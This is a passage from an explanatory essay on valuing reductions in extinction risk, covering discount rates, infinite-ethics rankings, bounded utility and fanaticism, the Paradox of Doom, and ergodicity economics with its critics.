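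V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) d(t) n(t) u(t) dt

With the technology, the future is worth s × k × V(T), where s is the chance of surviving the technology and k is how many times better it makes life. As long as V(T) is positive, the technology is worth having if sk is greater than 1, whatever the survival curve, the population or the discount rate. A technology that makes life twice as good would justify a risk of extinction of up to 50 per cent, and one that makes life ten times as good would justify up to 90 per cent. Ord finds the second figure disconcerting, but points out that a slower and more careful route to the same benefits may carry far less risk.

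Ord's derivation assumes that the total converges, but he added in a reply to a reader that the result holds at every finite horizon even if the infinite total diverges. Suppose a technology has k = 1.2 and s = 0.9, and is followed by an extinction rate anywhere between 0 and 0.1 per cent a year. It raises the expected value by 8 per cent at horizons of both a billion and 10^14 years, although the totals differ greatly. The ratio between the options with 50 and 51 per cent chances of survival is likewise constant, at 1.02.

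When a choice changes the later pattern of risk, the ranking of the options can depend on the time horizon. Suppose humanity faces an immediate 10 per cent risk of extinction, followed by a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year. One programme cuts the immediate risk to 1 per cent, and another halves the later risk. Over 100 years, the first programme is better, with 94 expected years of survival against 88. The ranking reverses at about 400 years, and over 1,000 years the first programme is worse, with 626 against 708. With no fixed horizon, the first programme is better only if the discount rate is above 0.45 per cent a year. Ord notes that the trade-off between years of delay and the probability of catastrophe also depends on discounting.

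The result also assumes that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. One reader objected that most existential risk comes from AI systems or undesirable groups of people taking control, not from extinction. If a takeover always leaves the world worth a fixed fraction w of its value otherwise, the discount factor still cancels, and the break-even chance of avoiding catastrophe becomes (1 − w)/(k − w). For k = 2, this is 50 per cent if w is 0, about 43 per cent if w is 0.25, and 60 per cent if w is −0.5. If w changes over time, the break-even chance again depends on the later pattern.

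### What no ranking can deliver

Every method of comparing infinite worlds has to give up some principle that seems obvious in finite ones. The Pareto principle holds that a world is better if everyone in it is better off. Full anonymity holds that only the pattern of welfare matters, not who has which level, so reordering even infinitely many people changes nothing. Suppose a world has one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone's welfare rises by 1, everyone is better off, yet there is still exactly one person at each level, so the new world is a reordering of the old one. The two principles therefore conflict, because the new world is better under Pareto but only equally good under full anonymity.

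Most proposals keep Pareto but only finite anonymity, under which swapping the welfare of finitely many people makes no difference. An example from Ord gives a good reason to reject full anonymity. It compares an infinite universe where 99 per cent of people on each planet are happy and 1 per cent are miserable with one where the proportions are reversed. Since both contain infinitely many of each, one can pair off the happy people in the two universes, and the miserable people too. Full anonymity would therefore make the two universes equally good.

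The Pareto principle can rank the same two worlds in opposite ways, depending on whether one applies it to people or to times. Suppose two people are born in each generation for ever, and each has a life worth 2. In another world, the same people are born one per generation, and each has a life worth 3. Every person is better off in the second world, so a person-by-person comparison ranks it higher. But each generation there has a total of 3 instead of 4, so the overtaking criterion, which adds up value by time, ranks the first world higher.

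Uncertainty creates another conflict. Suppose a policy has infinitely many possible results, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In the first, person 1 gains 1 and person 2 loses 2. In the second, person 2 gains 5 and person 3 loses 6, and in the third, person 3 gains 13 and person 4 loses 14. If each gain is twice the previous one plus 3, and each loss is 1 more than the gain in the same result, everyone gains in expectation. Person 2, for example, has a 1/2 chance of losing 2 and a 1/4 chance of gaining 5, an expected gain of 0.25. Yet every possible result is a net loss of 1. Tarsney and Wilkinson list this conflict among the unavoidable ones, and their principle for uncertain options gives no ranking when it arises.

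In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) proved that nobody can explicitly describe a ranking of endless welfare streams that compares every pair, respects Pareto and satisfies finite anonymity, even if such a ranking exists. Luc Lauwers reached a more general result in 2010. In a correction to Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen have since given a counterexample to one of its theorems, but they report that its core results stand.

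Choosing an ultrafilter would give Ord a complete ranking, but nobody could write it down or use it to settle the disputed pairs. A ranking that people can apply must leave some pairs unranked, unless they give up Pareto or finite anonymity. Tarsney and Wilkinson hope such gaps will be uncommon in real decisions, but they don't yet know which theory is correct or how many gaps it would leave.

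## Discounting, time horizons and bounded utility

Methods for comparing divergent totals change the arithmetic but not the value of each life. An older response prevents divergence by changing the values or the probabilities. One can give later welfare less weight, stop counting at some date, cap how good an outcome can be, or ignore very unlikely outcomes. All of these can also change the ranking of options whose totals were already finite.

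### What goes into a discount rate

Governments use a social discount rate to compare costs now with benefits later. According to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), the British government uses 3.5 per cent a year after inflation for projects of up to 30 years, and a declining rate after that. The 3.5 per cent comes from the formula

r = δ + L + μg

δ is pure time preference, and L is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the benefits or the people who would enjoy them. g is the growth of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people grow richer. If μ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the benefit they get from another pound.

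Only δ and L can apply to welfare itself. The term μg converts consumption into welfare. It implies that a pound does less good for a rich grandchild than for a poorer grandparent, but not that the grandchild's happiness counts for less. Because growth also makes the grandchild's life better, it weakens the case for saving money for future people but strengthens the case for ensuring they exist.

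Yew-Kwang Ng argues in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016) that future welfare should be discounted by 0.01 per cent a year or less, even where the right rate for consumption is about 5 per cent. Over 200 years, the higher rate divides the value of an extra dollar by about 17,000, while the lower rate reduces the value of welfare by 2 per cent. Extinction destroys welfare, so the lower rate applies.

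The next table assumes that welfare stays at its present level. At an annual rate of r, the whole future is worth 1/r years of present welfare. The last column gives the most one could spend on cutting an immediate extinction risk by one percentage point and still match the cost-effectiveness of a charity that buys a year of healthy life for $100, Thorstad's benchmark. It assumes eight billion people and a charity that could absorb the money.

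| Annual rate applied to welfare | Value of the future | Value of a one-point cut | Most one could spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (the consumption rate, misapplied) | 29 years | 0.29 years | $230 billion |
| 1% | 100 years | 1 year | $800 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 years | $8 trillion |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 100 years | $80 trillion |

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a great deal at any of these rates. A cut of 10^−8, which Bostrom considered, is worth only 8,000 years of life at a rate of 1 per cent, compared with the 100 million whole lives he calculated. Discounting therefore defeats the argument from tiny changes in probability, but a large change can still justify enormous spending.

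Decisions can depend on discount rates in this range. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics. He uses forecasts from a tournament of specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In one version of his model, using the specialists' forecasts, faster science is a mistake if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, the value implied by a 1 per cent discount rate. The superforecasters' estimate of the yearly extinction risk was about 140 times lower, and under that estimate holding science back would be justified only if the future had a very high value.

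Clancy also reviews growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a society chooses between inventing ordinary technology and safety technology. As the society gets richer, it shifts towards safety, and it shifts further if the value of extra consumption falls faster. A high μ, which raises the discount rate on consumption, therefore makes survival a higher priority in these models.

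### The case for and against pure time preference

The technical case for pure time preference goes back to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 studied rankings of endless streams of consumption. He wanted a ranking to be continuous, so that very small changes in a stream don't make it jump in the order, and sensitive, so that improving one period without worsening any other makes the stream rank higher. He proved that, given a few further conditions, such a ranking must show impatience in at least part of its range.

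Kenneth Arrow later restated the point with an example in which only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up yields a small return in every later period forever. Without time preference, the return adds up to infinity, so the first generation ought to save more unless it is already saving everything.

A low discount rate gives a finite answer that is still hard to accept. If savings earn 3 per cent a year and welfare is the logarithm of consumption, the best plan saves 97 per cent of the first year's income at a discount rate on welfare of 0.1 per cent, 66 per cent at 1 per cent, and nothing at 3 per cent. Arrow thought it morally unacceptable to demand very high savings from any generation, and counted this as a second argument for discounting.

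Discounting makes many infinite totals finite. If welfare per period has a ceiling, any positive discount rate is enough. In Wilkinson's model of multiplying settlements, the expected number of settlements stays constant when new ones appear exactly as fast as old ones die out. Discounting at a rate of δ a year then makes the expected totals of good and bad both finite. But if the number of settlements might grow faster than δ a year, both totals diverge.

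Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible". According to *The discount rate is not zero*, Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued that human welfare is worth the same whenever it occurs. In its example, an annual discount rate of 1 per cent makes the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now worth less than a third of one person's today.

People's impatience doesn't determine how much moral weight future welfare should get. Someone who prefers to have a treat sooner is trading off parts of their own life, whereas a social discount rate trades one person's welfare against another's. Impatience also doesn't give a consistent rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a survey of experiments in which the mean discount rate was about 33 per cent a year, while economists usually use about 5 per cent in models of whole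 economies.

Koopmans's proof shows that several attractive conditions can't all hold across every infinite stream. It doesn't show which condition to give up, or that later welfare matters less. Koopmans had set out to study impatience in consumers, not justice between generations. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (2012) keeps his general framework but singles out one of his conditions about separating periods from one another, and develops rules that give the future more protection.

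Ord objects to pure time preference because it alters finite comparisons to solve an infinite problem. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, preventing one death today is better than preventing 140 deaths 500 years from now, although nothing in that choice is infinite. He calls such changes premature when there are other ways to compare endless streams of value.

Arrow's worry about sacrifice is harder to dismiss, because it also arises with finite totals. Ord suggests, while discussing a different problem, that there may be limits to what morality demands, so that a generation is allowed to keep a large gain for itself even if a small gain for every later generation would be better. That would justify giving one's own generation some extra weight, but not a discount rate that compounds, under which people born in 3000 count for far less than people born in 2500.

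### Extinction risk as a discount rate

The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, discounted welfare only for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it, which it put at 0.1 per cent a year. Its total discount rate on consumption was about 1.4 per cent a year, and the rest came from growth. If welfare stays constant, replacing the 0.1 per cent with Ng's ceiling makes the future at least ten times as valuable.

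One ethical argument for this kind of discounting uses a thought experiment from the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, in which someone judges a policy impartially by imagining an equal chance of being each person it affects. This doesn't work for infinitely many people, because the chances must add up to 1, and infinitely many equal chances add up to either zero or infinity.

Extinction risk offers a way to avoid this. Each person's chance of being in a generation can be made proportional to the probability that the generation ever exists, instead of equal across generations. Suppose generations are all the same size and have probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on of existing. The chances of being in each are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Dividing each chance by the probability that the generation exists gives 1/2 for every generation, so none does worse merely because it comes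 late. Maximising expected welfare from this position is the same as extinction discounting.

The construction works only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. That number is infinite if the hazard falls as 1/t, or if the hazard rate is unknown and enough credence lies near zero. The proof also assumes that each person's welfare has upper and lower limits.

*The discount rate is not zero* assumes a catastrophe rate of about 1 in 1,087 a year for the next century, which falls to 1 in 10,000 a year over the following century and then stays fixed. Under these assumptions, humanity lasts another 8,200 years on average, with about a trillion more people. The essay concludes that longtermists give existential risk too much weight compared with global health.

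The figures only partly support that conclusion. On these assumptions, raising the chance of surviving the first century by one percentage point is worth about 89 years of the world's existence at its future population, or about 11 billion lives. That is far below the astronomical estimates, but few health programmes could match it.

The essay also argues that longtermists who count humanity's descendants should count the descendants of people saved today. If each lineage exactly replaces itself until extinction, saving one life leads to 93 lives in expectation (8,200 years divided by an 88-year lifespan). This would multiply the value of bednets by about 90 under the essay's assumptions, and by more if humanity lasts longer. The multiplier depends on saved lives permanently increasing the population, which they would no longer do if land or resources limited its size.

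A commenter objected that the expected future is short only if we are more than 99 per cent confident that humanity will never reach a stable, safe state. This is the same point Weitzman made about uncertain discount rates.

### The Paradox of Doom

If extinction risk works like a discount rate, a higher risk should make people care less about the future, including about preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this the Paradox of Doom.

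In their model, each period carries a constant chance m that a given person dies and a constant chance M that humanity goes extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of next period's consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m). Someone who cares equally about all their descendants multiplies it by (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors cancel and leave 1 − M. Only extinction risk then lowers the value, because children can consume what their dead parents saved unless humanity goes extinct.

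Suppose m is 1.25 per cent a year and M rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The selfish person's discount rate rises from 1.35 to 2.24 per cent. The altruist's rate rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but is still lower. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a serious risk of extinction will become more impatient and so less willing to pay to prevent it. They think this may help explain why societies spend so little on preventing pandemics and reducing the dangers of advanced AI.

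Ng's *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* illustrates this mistake with a house fire. If your house is likely to burn down, you have less reason to redecorate it, because new wallpaper is useful only if the house survives. But you have more reason to clear a firebreak, because that makes the house less likely to burn.

To see the difference in numbers, split the yearly hazard into B, which no policy can change, and X, which a programme could remove. With both risks present, the future is worth 1/(B + X) years of present welfare. With X gone, it is worth 1/B. Removing X for good therefore gains

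1/B − 1/(B + X) = X/(B(B + X))

The gain rises with X and falls with B. Calculations that still use B + X as the discount rate after the programme has removed X are mistaken. They give a gain of X/(B + X)², which is too low by a factor of (B + X)/B. All values in the table are in years of present welfare.

| | B = 0.1%, X = 0.1% | B = 0.1%, X = 0.9% | B = 0.9%, X = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future without any programme | 500 | 100 | 100 |
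| A 1% improvement in welfare for as long as humanity lasts | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Removing X for good | 500 | 900 | 11 |
| Removing X, with B + X wrongly kept as the discount rate | 250 | 90 | 10 |
| Halving X for good | 167 | 82 | 5 |

When the removable risk rises from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, the value of removing it rises from 500 to 900. The mistaken calculation produces the paradox by showing a fall from 250 to 90. If the unchangeable risk rises instead, the paradox is real. Both the ordinary improvement and the removal of X lose most of their value, because something else will probably destroy what they preserve.

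The value of halving X falls from 167 to 82, even though people can change X, because the remaining half is still large enough to end most of the future that the programme saves. In this model, the value of a small proportional cut in X rises with X until X equals B, and then falls. Ng likewise finds that a higher extinction probability can raise or lower the willingness to reduce it, and gives conditions for each.

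In the Simple Model, the value of an absolute cut in this century's risk depends only on the risk in later centuries. A danger that people face only this century therefore doesn't make a cut of the same size less valuable.

Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for interventions that people believe will lower the extinction risk, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities. But this exception covers every programme that anyone would fund to prevent extinction. That reduces the paradox to a plausible claim about people who think the danger is beyond their control.

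Models of climate policy can avoid the error by separating a policy's effect on later consumption from its effect on the hazard rate. Mejean (2017) does this in describing a policy that reduces consumption now, raises it later and lowers the hazard rate. Méjean et al., in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, compare policies that change the chance of an early extinction and find that this risk influences which policy ranks best more than climate damage does.

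### Stopping at a fixed date

A planner could count every year equally up to some date and ignore everything after it. If value per year is bounded, or at least has a finite expectation at every date, the expected total is finite whatever the extinction rate. Wilkinson's settlement model then also has a finite expected value, because the expected number of settlements by any given date is finite.

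A cut-off can mark a real ending, such as the date when the last stars burn out, but such an ending doesn't justify discounting the years before it. Growiec and Prettner show that if people knew the date of extinction, their discount rate until then would reflect only their own chance of dying.

A cut-off is a cruder moral rule than a discount rate. With a horizon of 1,000 years, a leak of nuclear waste that kills a million people in year 1,001 counts for less than one broken leg in year 999. If the horizon moves forward as time passes, next year's planner will care about victims whom this year's planner ignored, and may regret the plan. If the horizon stays at a fixed calendar date, survival matters less and less as that date approaches, until extinction in the final year counts as the loss of only one year of welfare.

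Ignorance about the far future is a better reason for adopting a time horizon than indifference to it. Nobody knows what people will want or need in 100,000 years, so it may be sensible to ignore most effects that far ahead. But the main consequence of extinction is easy to predict, because there would be no human welfare at any later date.

Reducing extinction risk remains a high priority under a long time horizon. With 1,000 years of constant welfare and no later danger, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 10 years of the present world's welfare, the same as at Stern's discount rate. A short horizon favours programmes that reduce an immediate danger over those that permanently lower the hazard rate.

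### Bounded utility and fanaticism

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that any utility function without an upper limit allows a gamble with infinite expected utility. The gamble follows the same pattern as the earlier example of humanity's uncertain lifespan, with a 1/2 chance of a prize with utility 2, a 1/4 chance of one with utility 4, and so on without limit. Arrow concluded that utility must have a limit.

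Without a bound on utility, a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble is worth more than any prize it can pay. Its owner should therefore refuse every finite offer for it, even though the prize is certain to be finite. Ord thinks the best response may be to give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible results, at least in infinite cases, though he admits that this has a drawback.

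A ceiling on each person's welfare won't keep the total finite if the number of people has no limit. The ceiling has to apply to whole outcomes. For example, the utility of an outcome with N happy lives could be

U = 1 − e^(−N/K)

Each extra life adds less than the one before, and no number of lives takes U above 1. The constant K determines how quickly the added value shrinks as the number of lives grows.

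Ord objects that the value of creating a happy life then depends on how many other happy lives there would be. If K is a trillion, an extra life in a world of ten trillion is worth 1/22,000 as much as one in an empty world. Saving a child would matter less if more people had lived in ancient Egypt, or if more people live in distant galaxies. In a universe with infinitely many good lives, U would already be at its ceiling, so saving the child would add nothing.

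The bound's effect on the value of reducing extinction risk depends on K. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving, with 10^14 lives if it does and 10^10 if it doesn't. To a risk-neutral person, cutting the risk of extinction by 10^−8 is worth about a million lives. With K at a trillion, it is worth about as much as saving 20,000 lives for certain, and a cut of 10^−14 is worth only a fiftieth of a life. But if the chance of survival is 99 per cent to begin with, the 10^−8 cut is again worth about a million lives. The bound, though meant to limit the weight given to the future, can also reduce the value of saving someone today, because doing so hardly changes U unless humanity dies out early, which is now unlikely.

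The main attraction of a ceiling is that it prevents fanaticism, the preference for a tiny chance of a large enough good over any certain finite good. Risk-neutral totalism is fanatical even without infinite values because, however small the probability, a large enough finite prize makes up for it. In Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an enormous but finite reward, and the victim's small credence in the promise is enough to justify handing over his wallet.

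Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every way of avoiding fanaticism has a serious drawback too. Suppose you can save a million lives for certain. Someone offers to exchange this for a 99.9 per cent chance of saving ten million, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks like a clear improvement, but after 20,000 of them you have about two chances in a billion of saving anyone.

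Beckstead and Thomas give three options. You can accept every exchange in the series, a fanatical choice that they call reckless. You can refuse at some step, which they call timid, because no prize, however large, would then make up for a slight drop in probability. Or you can approve of every exchange but deny that the last gamble is better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

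Bounded utility is a form of timidity. With K at a trillion, someone would accept seven exchanges, which would give them a 99.3 per cent chance of saving ten trillion lives, but refuse the eighth even if it offered infinitely many lives. This refusal is strange because the eighth exchange lowers the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point. Recklessness also has strange results, but only near the end of the series.

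Ord accepts the reckless ranking but denies that people must always act on it. Taking the tiny chance of an enormous good may be better and praiseworthy, but saving the million instead may still be permissible. On this view, extinction risk keeps its priority in the ranking, but not everyone is required to spend their money and time on it.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another timid policy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Following it would mean ignoring considerable harm in ordinary cases. If a million people each impose a 1-in-100,000 risk of death on somebody else, about ten people will die, even though each risk is below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. *The importance of ‘extremely unlikely’ events* (2017) reports that the expected cost of carbon dioxide emissions comes mostly from the unlikely cases in which the climate proves very sensitive to them. Leaving out those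 cases would remove most of the reason to worry about emissions.

In extinction-risk calculations, it matters whether a rule ignores improbable outcomes or small differences in probability. Suppose a donation raises the chance of survival from 50 per cent to 50.000001 per cent. A rule that ignores improbable outcomes has no effect here, because survival and extinction are both likely. Under a rule that ignores small differences in probability, the donation counts as achieving nothing. But if a million donors each make such a gift, they raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and anyone following that rule would have seen no point in giving.

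Ignoring improbable outcomes can still reduce the priority of extinction risk by removing the largest futures from the calculation. Tarsney's cautious estimate in favour of reducing existential risk came almost entirely from a one-in-a-million combination of space settlement and a very low hazard rate. Any probability threshold above one in a million would remove that combination if it were treated as a single possibility. The same threshold would also remove the likelier futures if they were divided finely enough.

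### Risk aversion and undefined expectations

Risk aversion doesn't require bounded utility. If utility is the cube root of value, for example, it rises without limit, but each equal addition to value adds less utility than the one before. An outcome a thousand times as good then has only ten times the utility, which may be enough to make a divergent expectation finite.

Wilkinson considers this as a reply to his own problem. If utility flattens enough in both directions, the extreme outcomes of the Aquila game contribute less and its expected utility is finite. Taking the cube root of every value, keeping its sign, is enough. Taking the square root is not quite enough, because each tenfold range of values still adds as much as the last to the positive and negative totals, so both grow without limit.

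Identical prospects then have equal expected utility, and adding a benefit to every outcome makes a prospect better. Wilkinson presents this as a surprising argument for risk sensitivity, since people may need to be sensitive to risk to compare any real options. He doesn't endorse the argument, because his extension of expected value theory also ranks his test cases and is neutral about risk. But he accepts that the argument could apply again if a realistic model of the future produced prospects that even his extension couldn't rank.

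Flattening the utility function enough for one model may not be enough for the next, because Menger's construction gives a gamble with infinite expected utility for any function without a ceiling. Only a function with a ceiling, and a floor for bad outcomes, keeps expected utility finite for every gamble.

Risk aversion has drawbacks in finite choices as well. If nothing else is at stake, someone who applies the cube root to the number of lives saved would save 10 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving 79. They would also save one life rather than take a 10^−8 chance of bringing about 10^16 lives, a chance that Bostrom's calculation values at 100 million lives. If the cube root applies to the value of the whole world instead, the answers depend on how much value the world already contains, as they do with a ceiling on utility.

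Risk aversion does not always favour preventing extinction. Suppose survival has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a good future and a 40 per cent chance of an equally bad one, while extinction has a value of zero. The expected value of survival is positive, and so is its expected utility if the utility function treats good and bad alike. But if the function gives bad outcomes twice the weight, the expected utility of survival is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 times the utility of the good future. Extinction then ranks higher because it carries no risk of a terrible future. As Wilkinson notes, whether preventing extinction ranks higher depends on the exact utility function, and the need for a defined expectation doesn't determine which one to use.

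## The ergodic argument: averages over time and repeated gambles

Discounting and risk aversion change what goes into an expected value, but some critics object to the averaging itself. An expected value is an average over all the ways history might go, and humanity will live through only one of them. The physicist Ole Peters has built a research programme called ergodicity economics on this objection. He judges a gamble by its effect on a single person's wealth over a long time.

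### What "ergodic" means

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, call a quantity ergodic if it meets two conditions. Its expected value must be the same at every date, and its average over time in a single history must approach that expected value, with probability one, as the time gets longer. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, writes this as

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ f(ω(t)) dt = ∫ f(ω) P(ω) dω

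where f is the quantity and ω is the state of the system. The left side is the average over time in one history, and the right side is the expected value. For example, score a coin toss 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The expected score is 1/2 on every toss, and the average score in one long run of tosses also approaches 1/2, so the score is ergodic.

Mathematicians usually apply the word "ergodic" to a whole system. In the standard definition, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) sets out, a system is ergodic if every set of states that its dynamics leave unchanged has a probability of either 0 or 1. Intuitively, the system doesn't split into separate regions that a history never leaves. Peters's definition applies to one quantity at a time, so one quantity can be ergodic while another that depends on the same coin tosses isn't. The economist Roger Farmer makes this point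 in *The Peters Paradox* about Peters's best-known example, in which the tosses of a fair coin are ergodic but the player's wealth isn't.

### The coin game

In that example, a player repeatedly bets all their wealth on a fair coin. Heads increases it by 50 per cent, and tails reduces it by 40 per cent. A player who starts with $100 has either $150 or $60 after one round, for an average of $105. After two rounds, they have a 1/4 chance of $225, a 1/2 chance of $90 and a 1/4 chance of $36, for an average of $110.25. The average keeps growing by 5 per cent a round.

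But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a gambler who gets equal numbers of each loses 10 per cent every two rounds, or about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds with a $100 stake, the mean result is about $13,150, while the typical result is about 52 cents.

The player needs at least 56 heads in 100 tosses to come out ahead, which has a probability of about 14 per cent. After 1,000 tosses, the chance of being ahead is about 1 in 7,000. The mean is high because a few histories produce very large gains. More than half of the mean after 100 tosses comes from histories with at least 71 heads, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 62,000.

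Peters's alternative is to choose the gamble with the highest growth rate over time. To calculate it, one first looks for a function of wealth whose average change per round is ergodic. If each round adds or subtracts fixed sums, that function is wealth itself. If each round multiplies wealth, it is the logarithm of wealth, and the growth rate of the coin game is

½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053

This growth rate is negative, so the player should refuse. If the player instead won $50 on heads and lost $40 on tails, regardless of wealth, the growth rate would be $5 a round and the player should accept.

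A player who can choose how much to stake gets the highest growth rate by staking a quarter of their wealth each round. Wealth in the typical history then grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. Gamblers have known this rule as the Kelly criterion since 1956, and Peters says his own contribution was to frame it as a question about ergodicity.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a version of the game to test PPO, a standard algorithm that trains software agents to maximize expected reward. The trained agents did better than an agent that always staked everything, but they still ended with less than they started with.

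### One history and no one to share with

Peters and Gell-Mann accept expected values when the quantity is ergodic, so that its expected value also describes what happens over time, or when a large group shares its resources. In the coin game, if two players toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after every round, they almost break even in a typical history. With three players, their wealth grows by about 1.6 per cent a round. If the players wait until the end to share, the group size they need grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

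Peters objects that taking an expected value treats people as if they could pool their results with copies of themselves in parallel universes, which neither a lone player nor humanity can do.

The usual illustration for existential risk is a gamble often credited to the philosopher Thomas Hurka. It has a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 per cent chance of ending the world. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who maximises expected value accepts every time.

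| Rounds | Expected value | Chance of survival | Value if the world survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 26% | 4 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 7.24 | 6 in 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Tyler Cowen put a version with better odds to the philosopher William MacAskill, with a 90 per cent chance of doubling in each of 200 rounds. The world's chance of surviving them all is less than one in a billion, but its expected value grows to about 10^51 times the original. The writer Nassim Taleb rejects such bets and also argues that cost-benefit analysis doesn't work at all when ruin is possible, because the order of events then matters.

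The table shows how strange it can be to follow expected value, but not that anyone who follows it has miscalculated. The expected value of ten rounds, 1,024 × 0.51^10, already includes the tiny chance of survival. People who accept the ten rounds can know that they will almost certainly end the world. Unlike their critics, they think that a 1 in 840 chance of a world 1,024 times as good makes up for this.

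The doubling gamble exposes a problem for risk-neutral people, though ergodic theory isn't needed to see it. However many rounds they have survived, one more raises the expected value by another 2 per cent, so no number of rounds is best and they never have a reason to stop. But someone who never stops is certain to end the world, so playing forever is worth nothing. The problem disappears if the number of rounds is limited or if the value of the world can't keep doubling.

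### Expected utility without parallel worlds

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, deny that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory applies even to a choice that a person makes only once. Nobody has to receive the average, just as nobody ever gets 3.5 from rolling a die. The person only has to imagine results that may not happen, as people do whenever they weigh a risk. In the best-known justifications of the theory, Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage derive it from conditions on consistent preferences, without mentioning averages over people or time.

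This seems right. It also leaves risk neutrality less well defended than it may appear, because those justifications allow almost any utility function, including Peters's logarithm.

Doctor and colleagues also give a counterexample to the growth-rate criterion. Someone with $10,000 has to choose between two three-round processes. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving them with a thousandth of a cent. Each round of the second has a 99.99 per cent chance of multiplying their wealth by 10 and a 0.01 per cent chance of multiplying it by 10^−200,000, so they have a better than 99.9 per cent chance of ending up with $10 million.

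Almost anyone would choose the second process, but the first has the higher growth rate. Measured in powers of ten, the first averages −3 a round, while the second averages 0.9999 − 20, or about −19. The result is absurd because the growth rate describes what happens over a very long time, and this person faces only three rounds. The disaster would take about 7,000 rounds to become more likely than not. Many existential risks are also rare and extremely severe, so a long-run rate can be a bad description of any period that people need to plan for.

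### Whether long-run growth is the right goal

The economist Paul Samuelson attacked the Kelly criterion in the 1970s, long before Peters took it up. According to *A resource theory of gambling* (2025), he argued that no single betting strategy can maximise every utility function, so the criterion can't be right for everyone. In the coin game, someone who stakes a quarter of their wealth each time will probably end up far richer after 100 rounds than someone who stakes everything. But the cautious player's mean result is about 3.5 times their starting wealth, compared with 131 times for the other player. A person who cares only about the mean has a reason to stake everything, even if they know they will probably end up poorer that way.

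Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches on a standard problem in which an investor divides money between shares and a safe asset. Let m be the expected return on shares above the safe return, and σ the volatility of shares. Under the growth-rate criterion, everyone should put a fraction m/σ² of their wealth in shares. In expected utility theory, the fraction is m/(γσ²), where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. The two fractions are equal when γ is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility.

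If shares are expected to earn 5 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20 per cent, then under the growth-rate criterion every investor should borrow and put 125 per cent of their wealth in shares. An investor with a γ of 3 should put in about 42 per cent.

Toda mainly argues that ergodicity economics makes too few predictions to count as science. "Pseudoscience" seems too strong, since he admits that the portfolio rule is testable in principle. His more damaging objection is that he finds no answer in the theory to a simple problem about how much to save and consume over a lifetime. Doctor and colleagues likewise object that people care about what they consume along the way as well as how much they have at the end. The same objection applies to humanity's future. A civilisation that flourishes for a million years and then dies out ends with nothing, but those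 good years still count towards the total value over time.

Ergodicity economics has some experimental support. Researchers in Copenhagen, led by the neuroscientist Oliver Hulme, gave people about $150 and had them make 312 choices between gambles with fixed sums at stake, then did the same with gambles that multiplied their wealth. Peters reports that all participants became more cautious when the gambles were multiplicative, as his theory predicts. The experiment had only 18 participants, judging by the total of 11,232 choices.

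Doctor and colleagues suggest another explanation. The experimenters drew 10 of the 312 choices at random to determine the payout, so participants couldn't know the odds of their final winnings. These odds were harder to judge in the multiplicative game, and people tend to avoid gambles with unclear odds. Regardless of the explanation, we can't infer how people ought to choose when extinction is possible from how they choose between small sums of money.

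Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as "traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification". They argue that, contrary to Peters's hopes, no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology.

Peters and ten co-authors answered Ford and Kay in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023). They interpret the criticism as saying that their theory works only where no measurable uncertainty is left, and reply that uncertainty is large in the cases their model covers. In a rejoinder, Ford and Kay (2024) say that the eleven authors misread them and that their criticism remains unanswered.

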